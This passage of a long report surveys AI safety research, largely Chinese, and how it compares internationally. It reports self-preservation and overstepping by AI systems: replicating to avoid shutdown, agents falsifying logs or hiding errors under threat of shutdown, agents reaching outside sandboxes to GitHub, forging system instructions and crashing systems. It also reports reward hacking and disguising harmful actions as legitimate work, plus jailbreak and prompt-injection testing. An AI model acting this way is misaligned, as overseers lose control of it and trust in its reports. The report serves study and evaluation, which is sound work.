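In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems could copy themselves without human help. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes tests of systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models are open-weight and were weaker than the leading models of the time.

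The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if it ended with a separate, working copy of the system. In ten trials each, the Llama system succeeded five times and the Qwen system nine times.

Ten trials are enough to show that something is possible but too few to measure how often it happens. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 81% for the Llama system and from about 55% to nearly 100% for the Qwen system. These intervals overlap, so the results do not establish that Qwen was better at the task.

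The Fudan team also tested scenarios in which a system copied itself to avoid being shut down, or in which each copy made another. They warned that such chains of copies could lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems.

A larger study followed in March 2025. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, and that more capable models tended to do better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks and found minimal risk. The Fudan team said it had followed the same protocol and reached a different conclusion.

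The strongest technical objection is that each model's files were already on a computer that could run them, so the task resembled installing a program twice. Outside a laboratory, a runaway system would also have to obtain its own files, find and pay for powerful hardware, and keep running after people noticed it. The objection applies less to an open-weight model, because its files are free to download, but it would still need the hardware and have to avoid discovery.

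The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. It concluded that the five frontier models it examined posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could often rent computing power or copy files past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The British and Fudan results are compatible, since a system can succeed at the step Fudan tested and fail at others. The institute also found that models were improving quickly, so its conclusion may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

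Another objection is that the Fudan systems were instructed to copy themselves, which shows that they could do it but not that they were inclined to. The March 2025 paper describes cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, which partly answers this objection. However, a few cases under artificial conditions don't show how often this would happen in normal use.

Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested whether models were inclined to replicate. It put 21 models in situations where replication might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in resources. The researchers separately assessed whether each model recognised that it needed to act, formed the intention to replicate, succeeded in making a copy, and checked that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. This is more useful to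 know than how often models succeed when directly ordered to replicate, but the scenarios were designed to encourage replication, and a model could show the tendency at an early stage without producing a working copy.

The laboratory's risk report of July 2025 placed most models in the green zone for self-replication and none beyond the red line. Seven months earlier, the Fudan team had announced that two weaker models had already crossed it. Much of the difference comes from how the line is defined. The Fudan team counts a model as crossing it once the model can make a working copy of itself. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework also requires the developer to consider the environment and the source of the threat, so the ability to make a copy in a laboratory may be only an early warning.

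The framework's definition is more useful for deciding whether to halt a release. The Fudan result still has some value as an early sign, because the test measured a step that a dangerous system would need, but the paper's title overstates the finding. These criticisms concern the design of the test and the meaning of "red line", and would apply equally to a paper from California. Readers can also compare the finding with work from another Shanghai institution to judge how far to trust it.

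### Agent safety in 2026

Tests like Fudan's take a long time to build, and a careless design can make a model's behaviour look more alarming than it is. In 2026, a team around Yang Min, the Fudan computer scientist behind the replication studies, proposed a system called AutoControl Arena to automate them. In its test environments, ordinary program code handles files, databases and the results of the agent's commands, which must stay consistent, while a language model writes the dialogue and other details that can vary.

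A test might have an agent manage a company's accounts and find a payment that its manager wants to hide. If a language model simulated everything, it might give a different amount for the payment halfway through, and the agent's odd reaction wouldn't show whether it was honest. Keeping the accounts in a real database fixes the amount, while the language model plays the manager. This gives researchers some of the reliability of a test built by hand, with much less work.

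In the team's evaluations, weaker agents caused harm mostly through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise their actions as legitimate work. If this holds more widely, fewer visible accidents would be poor evidence that agents were becoming safer.

A study from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested agents on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs or hid errors when they seemed to face shutdown, and others bent rules to serve a particular person or organisation. Models with stronger reasoning did not misbehave less; they deceived less often but broke rules more openly and justified doing so.

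The researchers chose dilemmas in which refusing meant failing the task, so the 65% figure does not mean that agents behave this way in most of their ordinary work. To estimate the danger, a developer would also need to know how common such situations are.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a system for detecting unsafe behavior by AI agents. The system, AgentDoG, reviews a record of an agent's actions and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory released versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many companies to run alongside their agents. It also released a test set of 500 interactions, checked by people and covering about 1,575 tools. According to the laboratory, AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger general-purpose models. The laboratory built both the monitor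 and the benchmark, so independent tests on other data would make that claim more convincing.

Companies publish some of this research too. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team concludes that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference with Triolo, reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. The Qwen paper fits his account fairly well, since a coding agent that cheats on its tests also writes bad code, which gives a company a commercial reason to study the problem.

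### How the topics compare with Western research

Labenz, a podcast host who follows American safety research closely, regards many Chinese papers as close counterparts of Western ones. He pairs *Evaluation Faking*, a 2025 Chinese paper on models that change their behavior when they detect a test, with Anthropic's work on the same subject, and the Chinese benchmark *DeceptionBench* with research by Apollo. His examples show that researchers in both countries study evaluation, deception and replication in similar terms. His list cannot show how typical such papers are, because he would naturally notice the ones that resemble American research.

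The available numbers suggest one difference, in interpretability. In Concordia AI's spring 2024 data, alignment was the most common subject, and research on the internals of frontier models was scarce. In the 2026 classification of conference papers, interpretability was the largest topic, at 28% of the safety papers.

This comparison is weak because the conference papers come from all countries, including China, and most are more recent than Concordia AI's data. Concordia AI also excludes work on smaller models, where much interpretability research happens, and says this partly explains the low number.

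The gap has probably narrowed since then. In March 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of "moral indifference" in language models, which examines the difference between giving acceptable answers and having internal representations that distinguish right from wrong. Researchers at Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba have used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to look for the features involved in safety.

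Chinese researchers have also studied biological models. A team from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton used 429 known toxins and viral proteins to build a test for protein models. Their attacks got past the safeguards of some widely used models in up to 70% of attempts. Joint papers like this one count as both Chinese and American research.

Labenz expected to find a distinctively Chinese approach to alignment, perhaps one that drew on Confucian ethics, and asked about it repeatedly. One professor told him that researchers of his generation were engineers who had never studied the philosophy. Most of the people he met preferred models that follow clear rules to models with a character of their own. Western researchers are also divided on this question. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a benchmark called FLAMES that tests for Chinese values such as harmony alongside ordinary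 harmlessness. It measures whether a model's answers respect those values, but doesn't use a philosophical tradition to decide what a model should be.

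## How often Chinese developers publish safety test results

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for their models. In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results published by launch day. But SemiAnalysis counted every size and version of a model separately and gave no comparable figure for American companies.

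### What SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count runs to 15 September 2026 and, according to the Arabic news site Arab48, includes 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (documents that describe a model for its users), launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

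A result qualified if it concerned a named model and gave a number or a substantive conclusion. It could cover harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A statement that a model refused 96% of requests for malware would qualify, unlike a statement that it had "undergone rigorous safety testing".

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
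|---|---|---|
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result published, timing not given | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not in any of these groups | 13 | 1.5% |

The figure for late results comes from the Russian news site SecurityLab, which reports a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Subtracting the reported figures from the totals gives the last row and the six results without a date. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date those six. News reports on the count do not explain the 13 other releases, which probably had some safety material that fell short of the standard, such as a general claim about testing.

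Few of the published results concern the most serious risks. Only four of the nine launch documents covered behavioural safety, and only three included tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. According to the Indian Express, SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest.

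Chinese developers published no safety test results for 93% of their reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That share is slightly lower than the 94.9% for all releases, but SecurityLab calls reasoning models the most noticeable gap. The gap matters mainly because these models are improving fastest.

### How variants lower the percentage

SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's safety test results toward its other sizes and versions. Suppose an invented company, Qinghe AI, tests its flagship thoroughly and publishes the results. It then releases twenty variants, such as small models for phones and a version for programmers, without publishing separate results for them. Its disclosure rate is one in 21, or 4.8%. A competitor that tests and reports on its flagship equally well but releases only two such variants scores 33%.

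The two companies are equally open about their best models, yet one scores seven times higher. SemiAnalysis warned against using its company percentages to rank safety, because companies name model versions and sizes differently.

The strict rule is still reasonable because further training can weaken a model's safeguards, as the Peking University experiments on "elasticity" showed. Qinghe's tests of its flagship are therefore weak evidence about the safety of its programming model. They are probably better evidence about a compressed copy that has had no further training. SemiAnalysis's rule is more useful for judging whether a particular download is safe, but finding out whether companies test their most powerful models requires a count of flagships.

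Nobody seems to have counted results for flagship models alone, but the totals can be used to roughly estimate the highest possible rate. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, most of which cannot have been flagships. If each company had released five flagships, and every published result was for one of them, 69% of the 45 flagships would have a result and 20% would have had one by launch. The true rates would be lower if some results were for smaller models.

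The number of flagships is an assumption, and the 3.6% figure depends heavily on how a flagship is defined. But nine results by launch day is an average of one per company in almost six years, so publication by launch would be uncommon under any plausible definition. The 3.6% figure also covers years before China's generative AI rules and the industry's safety pledge of December 2024, so it may understate current practice.

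### Private testing and the missing American figure

A company that publishes no safety test results may still test its models. Chinese law requires many services to pass a safety assessment before launch, and ChinaTalk notes that the list of approved companies is public. However, outsiders cannot tell from the list how a model performed.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, also tests Chinese models, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found serious risks, but that most published results are anonymous. Regulators and researchers can learn of a common weakness from anonymous results, but customers can't use them to choose between models.

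The evidence of private testing for catastrophic risks is weaker. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before a release without disclosing it. Nobody outside the company can check this. If it is true, DeepSeek could improve its disclosure record by publishing the results it already has.

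The count also cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches. But American companies also release smaller and updated versions of their models, so SemiAnalysis's rule would lower their percentages too, by an unknown amount.

SecurityLab claims in its headline that China "threw out safety rules" to beat Silicon Valley. The count does not support this national framing, because SemiAnalysis measured whether companies published safety test results, and China had no rule requiring them to do so. SecurityLab also says in the article that the companies may have tested their models internally. Dismissing the count because SemiAnalysis is American would be equally mistaken, since the companies' documents are public and a researcher in Beijing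 could correct the total by pointing to any results it missed.

### A comparison under one standard

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies from several countries by the same criteria in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, graded each company in each area, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades.

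The table shows the overall scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F, and the grades in four of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
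| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment is the area closest to SemiAnalysis's question. Its indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The experts graded what companies had done for their current flagships, so variants did not affect the result. All five American-owned companies passed, xAI only narrowly, and all three Chinese companies failed. These grades are better evidence of a national gap than the 3.6% figure.

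The gap varies by area. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the handling of serious incidents. Six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very advanced AI, and none scored above D+.

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", and points out that the United States, China and Europe each have one company with an overall F. However, the top four companies are all American-owned. Mistral ranked last even though it is based in Europe, which has strict AI laws.

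Some of the criteria suit Western companies better. The information-sharing grade depends partly on reporting to a G7 process and supporting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China is in neither the G7 nor the EU. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. These criteria could partly explain a low information-sharing grade, but they do little to explain the F for risk assessment.

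Because the index relies on public evidence and survey answers, it can miss private testing. It covers only three Chinese companies, leaving out Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, among others, so one unusual company can change the overall result for China.

Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous edition, from December 2025, praised China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, which gave its companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. All three Chinese companies received a D or D-. By July 2026, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F. The reviewers now described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

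None of the three companies had published its own safety framework. Several people who spoke to Graylin and colleagues argued that American limits on computing power can undermine safety. A shortage of chips could reduce testing, but it is a poor reason for a company not to publish the results of tests it has already run.

### What the companies have disclosed

DeepSeek has published both general assurances and specific results. In a company document described by Arab48, DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, runs simulated attacks on them and has internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis would not count any of this as a result. But according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers include a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

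The figure is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent one so unflattering. DeepSeek says a separate "risk control system" deals with the problem. That claim needs more evidence, because the China Media Project still obtained weapons instructions through DeepSeek's own website.

In 2026, Chinese companies also disclosed problems that appeared during training. Colville reviewed their technical papers for signs of reward hacking and agents reaching outside their sandboxes (closed environments for running a model safely).

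- **DeepSeek** reported that a model reached the code-hosting site GitHub after other routes had failed, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- **Z.ai and Xiaomi** reported that agents used the network access in their sandboxes to look for answers elsewhere.
- **Moonshot** wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems, but did not mention any tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in a misconfigured sandbox, it went straight to GitHub.
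- **MiniMax** described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

In a paper published in late September, Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The study did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to repeat the test, but Alibaba also reported its own model's attempts.

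None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly configured sandbox or attacked another organisation. Colville found no outside evidence of such a case either. Readers can still learn more about loss of control from these papers than from a score for rude or toxic answers. Yet under SemiAnalysis's rule, a toxicity score counts as a safety result, while an account of crashed servers may not.

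### Z.ai and the December 2024 pledge

Z.ai disclosed little about one model, then delayed the next. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had reported no results for agent security. CAISI tests this by checking whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents can hijack an agent.

In August 2026, Z.ai initially withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

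A delay gives a company time to find weaknesses while it can still change or withdraw the model. It also helps to advertise the model as powerful, and Z.ai was claiming at the time that GLM-5.3 rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. A company can have both motives. Z.ai could show how much safety work it did during the delay by publishing its test results and any changes it made because of them.

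A company can test a model without publishing the result, so SemiAnalysis's totals cannot show whether the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 pledge have kept their promise to test their models. The totals also combine releases from before and after the pledge. A separate figure for 2025 and 2026 would at least show whether publication had become more common.

Z.ai also withdrew a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, and announced that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. Z.ai had said the ledger listed only flaws that were already public. The normal practice of keeping a new flaw secret until it can be repaired would not explain removing flaws that were already known. Colville points to China's rules on how researchers and companies disclose vulnerabilities, and concludes that such disclosure channels depend on the government's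 approval.

### Incident reports go to the authorities

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, issued in 2025, require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, according to Colville, not to the public. The United States also has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure, so OpenAI and Anthropic could largely decide what to publish about their agents' break-ins in 2026.

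If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers during a test, and the incident was serious enough, officials should receive a report. They could then order repairs or warn other companies, but patients and foreign researchers might never hear of it. If the agents only deceived their evaluators and damaged nothing, the case might not count as a cybersecurity incident.

The reviewers who praised China's incident-reporting rules in 2025 had some reason to, because a duty to inform officials is better than none, but it helps outsiders much less. In the Hugging Face case, the public first heard about the attack from the victim and later from OpenAI. Colville thinks the public can rely less on either kind of disclosure in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping.

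Insiders could also reveal a break-in, but the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Colville's doubt rests on specific rules and the government's record, not just on nationality, but it is not evidence that any Chinese company has hidden a break-in. Still, with so few ways for news of one to get out, the lack of a published case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

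## The Singapore Consensus and the institutes of Singapore, Japan and South Korea

The Singapore Consensus is a non-binding list of research priorities for AI safety. Scientists from 11 countries, including China and the United States, drew it up in 2025, and scientists from 13 countries revised it in 2026. Chinese and American companies differ widely in how much they publish about their safety tests, but researchers from both countries agreed on a long list of problems to study. Singapore, Japan and South Korea also have government-backed safety institutes, which do more concrete work by running joint tests with other governments.

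### Two meetings in Singapore

A committee of eight drafted the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) from the first *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the British safety institute. More than 100 people discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it several times in response to comments.

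The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, followed much the same procedure, and the new edition appeared in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wanted *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to bring together points of broad agreement. This method makes disagreement hard to see, because if the organisers soften or drop a disputed point, readers may never learn that anyone raised it.

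Chinese institutions gained more committee seats between the two editions than those of any other country.

| Location of the member's institution | 2025 committee | 2026 committee |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 5 |
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |

Outside the committees, 13 contributors came from organisations in mainland China in 2025 and 14 in 2026, but the mix of employers changed. In 2025 they came from universities, state-backed laboratories and Concordia AI. The 2026 list adds staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the testing company RealAI, as well as two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. A Concordia AI researcher was one of the three lead writers in 2026, whereas nobody from a Chinese organisation had coordinated the writing in 2025. Neither list includes anyone from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

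Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to both editions. No one from the American government's testing body, now called CAISI, contributed to either, but the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes took part both times.

### The research areas and what changed in 2026

The 2025 edition had three research areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which covers how society prepares for failures and recovers from them. Bengio and colleagues made this a separate area, rather than a small part of the section on control, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

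Suppose a company is building an AI model for biologists. To assess the risk, researchers could compare how far novices get towards making a dangerous virus with and without the model. During development, the company could remove texts about biological weapons from the training data. It could control the finished system with software that monitors the model's actions and stops dangerous ones. Resilience would include measures outside the company, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

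The new edition treats criminal misuse, open-weight models and systems that undermine human oversight as more urgent. Its contributors note that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping someone make biological weapons. The contributors think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

The Singapore Consensus cites the Fudan University replication studies, among others, as early evidence about particular capabilities, but does not take them to show that current systems could escape human control altogether. This is a more cautious reading than the Fudan team's claim that models had crossed a red line, even though Pan Xudong of Fudan contributed to the Consensus.

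A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. For example, an agent that books flights might be allowed to read its user's calendar but not to delete their email. Another is interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it works. Engineers already have tools for some of the principles, but the behaviour of many agents working together is still largely a research problem.

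### One priority in detail: open-weight models

The 2026 edition treats the safety of open-weight models as a shared international interest because these models spread across borders. It gives estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The contributors recommend three lines of work to develop safeguards that survive retraining.

The most promising method is to filter the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others, who removed text about biological hazards before training a model. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to later training on that material as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

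The result fits Peking University's theory of "elasticity", since fine-tuning can return a model to its earlier behaviour but cannot restore knowledge it never had. However, researchers do not yet know which dangerous abilities filtering can prevent, and sorting web-scale text in many languages is expensive and error-prone.

A second approach, called unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. So far it has been fragile. When other researchers attacked the best methods, the protection lasted only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model. A training run that short would not delay a determined attacker for long.

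The third is to test a model as an attacker would use it. Before releasing the weights, a developer would retrain a copy on harmful material and measure what the copy could do. Few developers do this, and those who do cannot be sure they have found the worst case, because an attacker may have better data or a better method.

Even a perfect test would not settle whether to release a model. Open weights help independent researchers and keep power from gathering in a few companies. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that some models would be too dangerous to release openly and that keeping others closed would concentrate too much power, but it does not specify which models belong in each group. An Alibaba employee could therefore support it without accepting any limit on Alibaba's releases.

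### What the Consensus commits anyone to

Contributors to both editions speak for themselves, not their employers. The Consensus sets no budgets, deadlines or duties, and describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one. A company whose staff took part is therefore not committed to following any of its recommendations.

The agreement is also looser than the word "consensus" suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that contributors largely agreed on priorities but differed over how to rank them. A long, unranked list is easy to support, since someone who considers loss of control far-fetched can still want better defences against fraud. CAICT's staff, for instance, could contribute to a document that treats loss of control as urgent, although CAICT had ranked the risk fairly low.

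The Consensus is more useful as a guide to what rivals could share. It builds on work by Bucknall and colleagues, who looked for safety research that competing countries could cooperate on at little risk to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI developers might likewise share a filter that removes weapons instructions from training data, since none of them gains from keeping such text. Alibaba and OpenAI adopting the same filter would be much stronger evidence of agreement than two names on a list.

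A research agenda also can't give companies a motive to use its results. The Singapore Consensus concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies use them. It also argues that treating AI as an adversarial race between global powers is bad for people in every country. This is a political judgement that many readers will find persuasive, but agreement on technical research does not prove it.

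### The *International AI Safety Report* and the scientists' dialogues

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, summarises what researchers know about AI risks and makes no policy recommendations. Governments nominate its advisory panel, but the panel only comments on drafts, and an independent team has full control of the content. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides the chair. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, is listed with a Chinese organisation. Most of the others work in North America or Europe, so the advisers represent a much wider range of countries than the writers' institutions do.

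The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States or Russia. The word "including" introduces the list, so it could be incomplete, but it names 29 countries, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus also counts 29 national governments behind the report. The American government therefore seems not to be among them, although many of the writers work at American universities. The list of governments therefore doesn't show how much American research went into the report.

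The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, which began in Britain in October 2023. Their statements are more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, participants called for red lines that no AI system should cross. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The other red lines concern seeking power, helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, and misleading developers or regulators about these dangers.

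The red line on copying concerns what a system can do, so it is closer to the Fudan team's definition than to Shanghai AI Laboratory's stricter one. The scientists could ask for red lines, but only governments and companies can enforce them, and they would first have to agree on what counts as crossing one.

Several people took part in all three efforts, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Agreement between the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide scientific view than agreement between separate groups would be.

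### Three institutes and two laws

Singapore, Japan and South Korea set up their safety institutes in 2024 inside existing organisations. None of the institutes licenses models or can block a release.

- **Singapore** gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Singapore AISI's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a 2026 exercise in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data. The applications behaved inconsistently and lacked adequate protection in several languages.
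- **Japan** placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It develops methods and guidance for testing, and in September 2024 it published guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- **South Korea** placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. It studies risks and develops tests, and has worked with Singapore's institute on a study of whether AI agents can do routine office tasks without leaking data.

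The Japanese and South Korean institutes work under different laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. It adds further safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Japan's AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes research and use. It sets no fines, so the government relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation.

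### Joint tests in ten languages

All three institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have run several tests together, mainly to find out how institutes in different countries can measure the same thing.

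The second joint test examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated up to 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators then checked its classifications.

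The third test, which the network published in July 2025, examined models' actions instead of their conversation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two unnamed models that worked as agents with simulated tools such as email and banking. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The languages were the same as before, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay.

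| | Conversation test | Agent test (fraud and data leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, including English | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | up to 699 | 156 |
| Average success rate, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Average success rate, weaker model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | up to 18.9% | 15–41% |

In the conversation test, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. However, both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

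The better model's 54% failure rate includes both harmful actions and failures on harmless tasks. Agents passed malicious tasks only if they refused them. They could fail harmless tasks by refusing to help or, in some cases, by using a tool incorrectly, and they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A company deciding whether to trust an agent with customers' data would need separate figures for harm and incompetence.

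The two columns also cannot show precisely how much riskier agents are than chatbots, because the models and tasks were different. The agent test found no consistent pattern across languages. Each language had 156 tasks, so three tasks can move a score by about two percentage points, and each result came from a single run.

The findings on AI judges may be the most useful, since developers increasingly use one model to check another. In one conversation, a user asked whether he could use a lock of a named man's hair for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a professional. The AI judge accepted the answer because it included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test. Vij and colleagues found that this was the most common kind of disagreement. The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, then Telugu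 (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), so a company that relied on the judge could badly misjudge its model's safety outside English.

South Korea's institute used the agent test to study the effects of model size and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It varied the temperature in eleven steps, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models mostly passed more often than smaller ones, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud. Seah and colleagues could not say whether the model or the AI judges caused this.

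Members did not have equal influence over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the multilingual test as "extractive collaboration" for Kenya. Kenyan staff annotated answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, while Singapore ran the models and built the tools. The label is harsh, since members discussed the categories of harm together and Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors. In the agent test, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own.

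China does not belong to the network, although CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes. The network therefore tests Chinese-language safeguards without a Chinese institute. Australia ran its own Mandarin test, and Canada handled Cantonese. The Canadian team translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. A partner in Hong Kong could have judged the answers by local laws and customs.

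The United States is a member but is not listed as a participant in either test. The Chinese government has a nominee on the *International AI Safety Report* panel, and staff of a Chinese state think tank helped with the Singapore Consensus. The American government seems to be absent from both. American and Chinese scientists work together in several of these efforts, but their governments' testing bodies do not.

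## Safety research in India, Africa and Latin America

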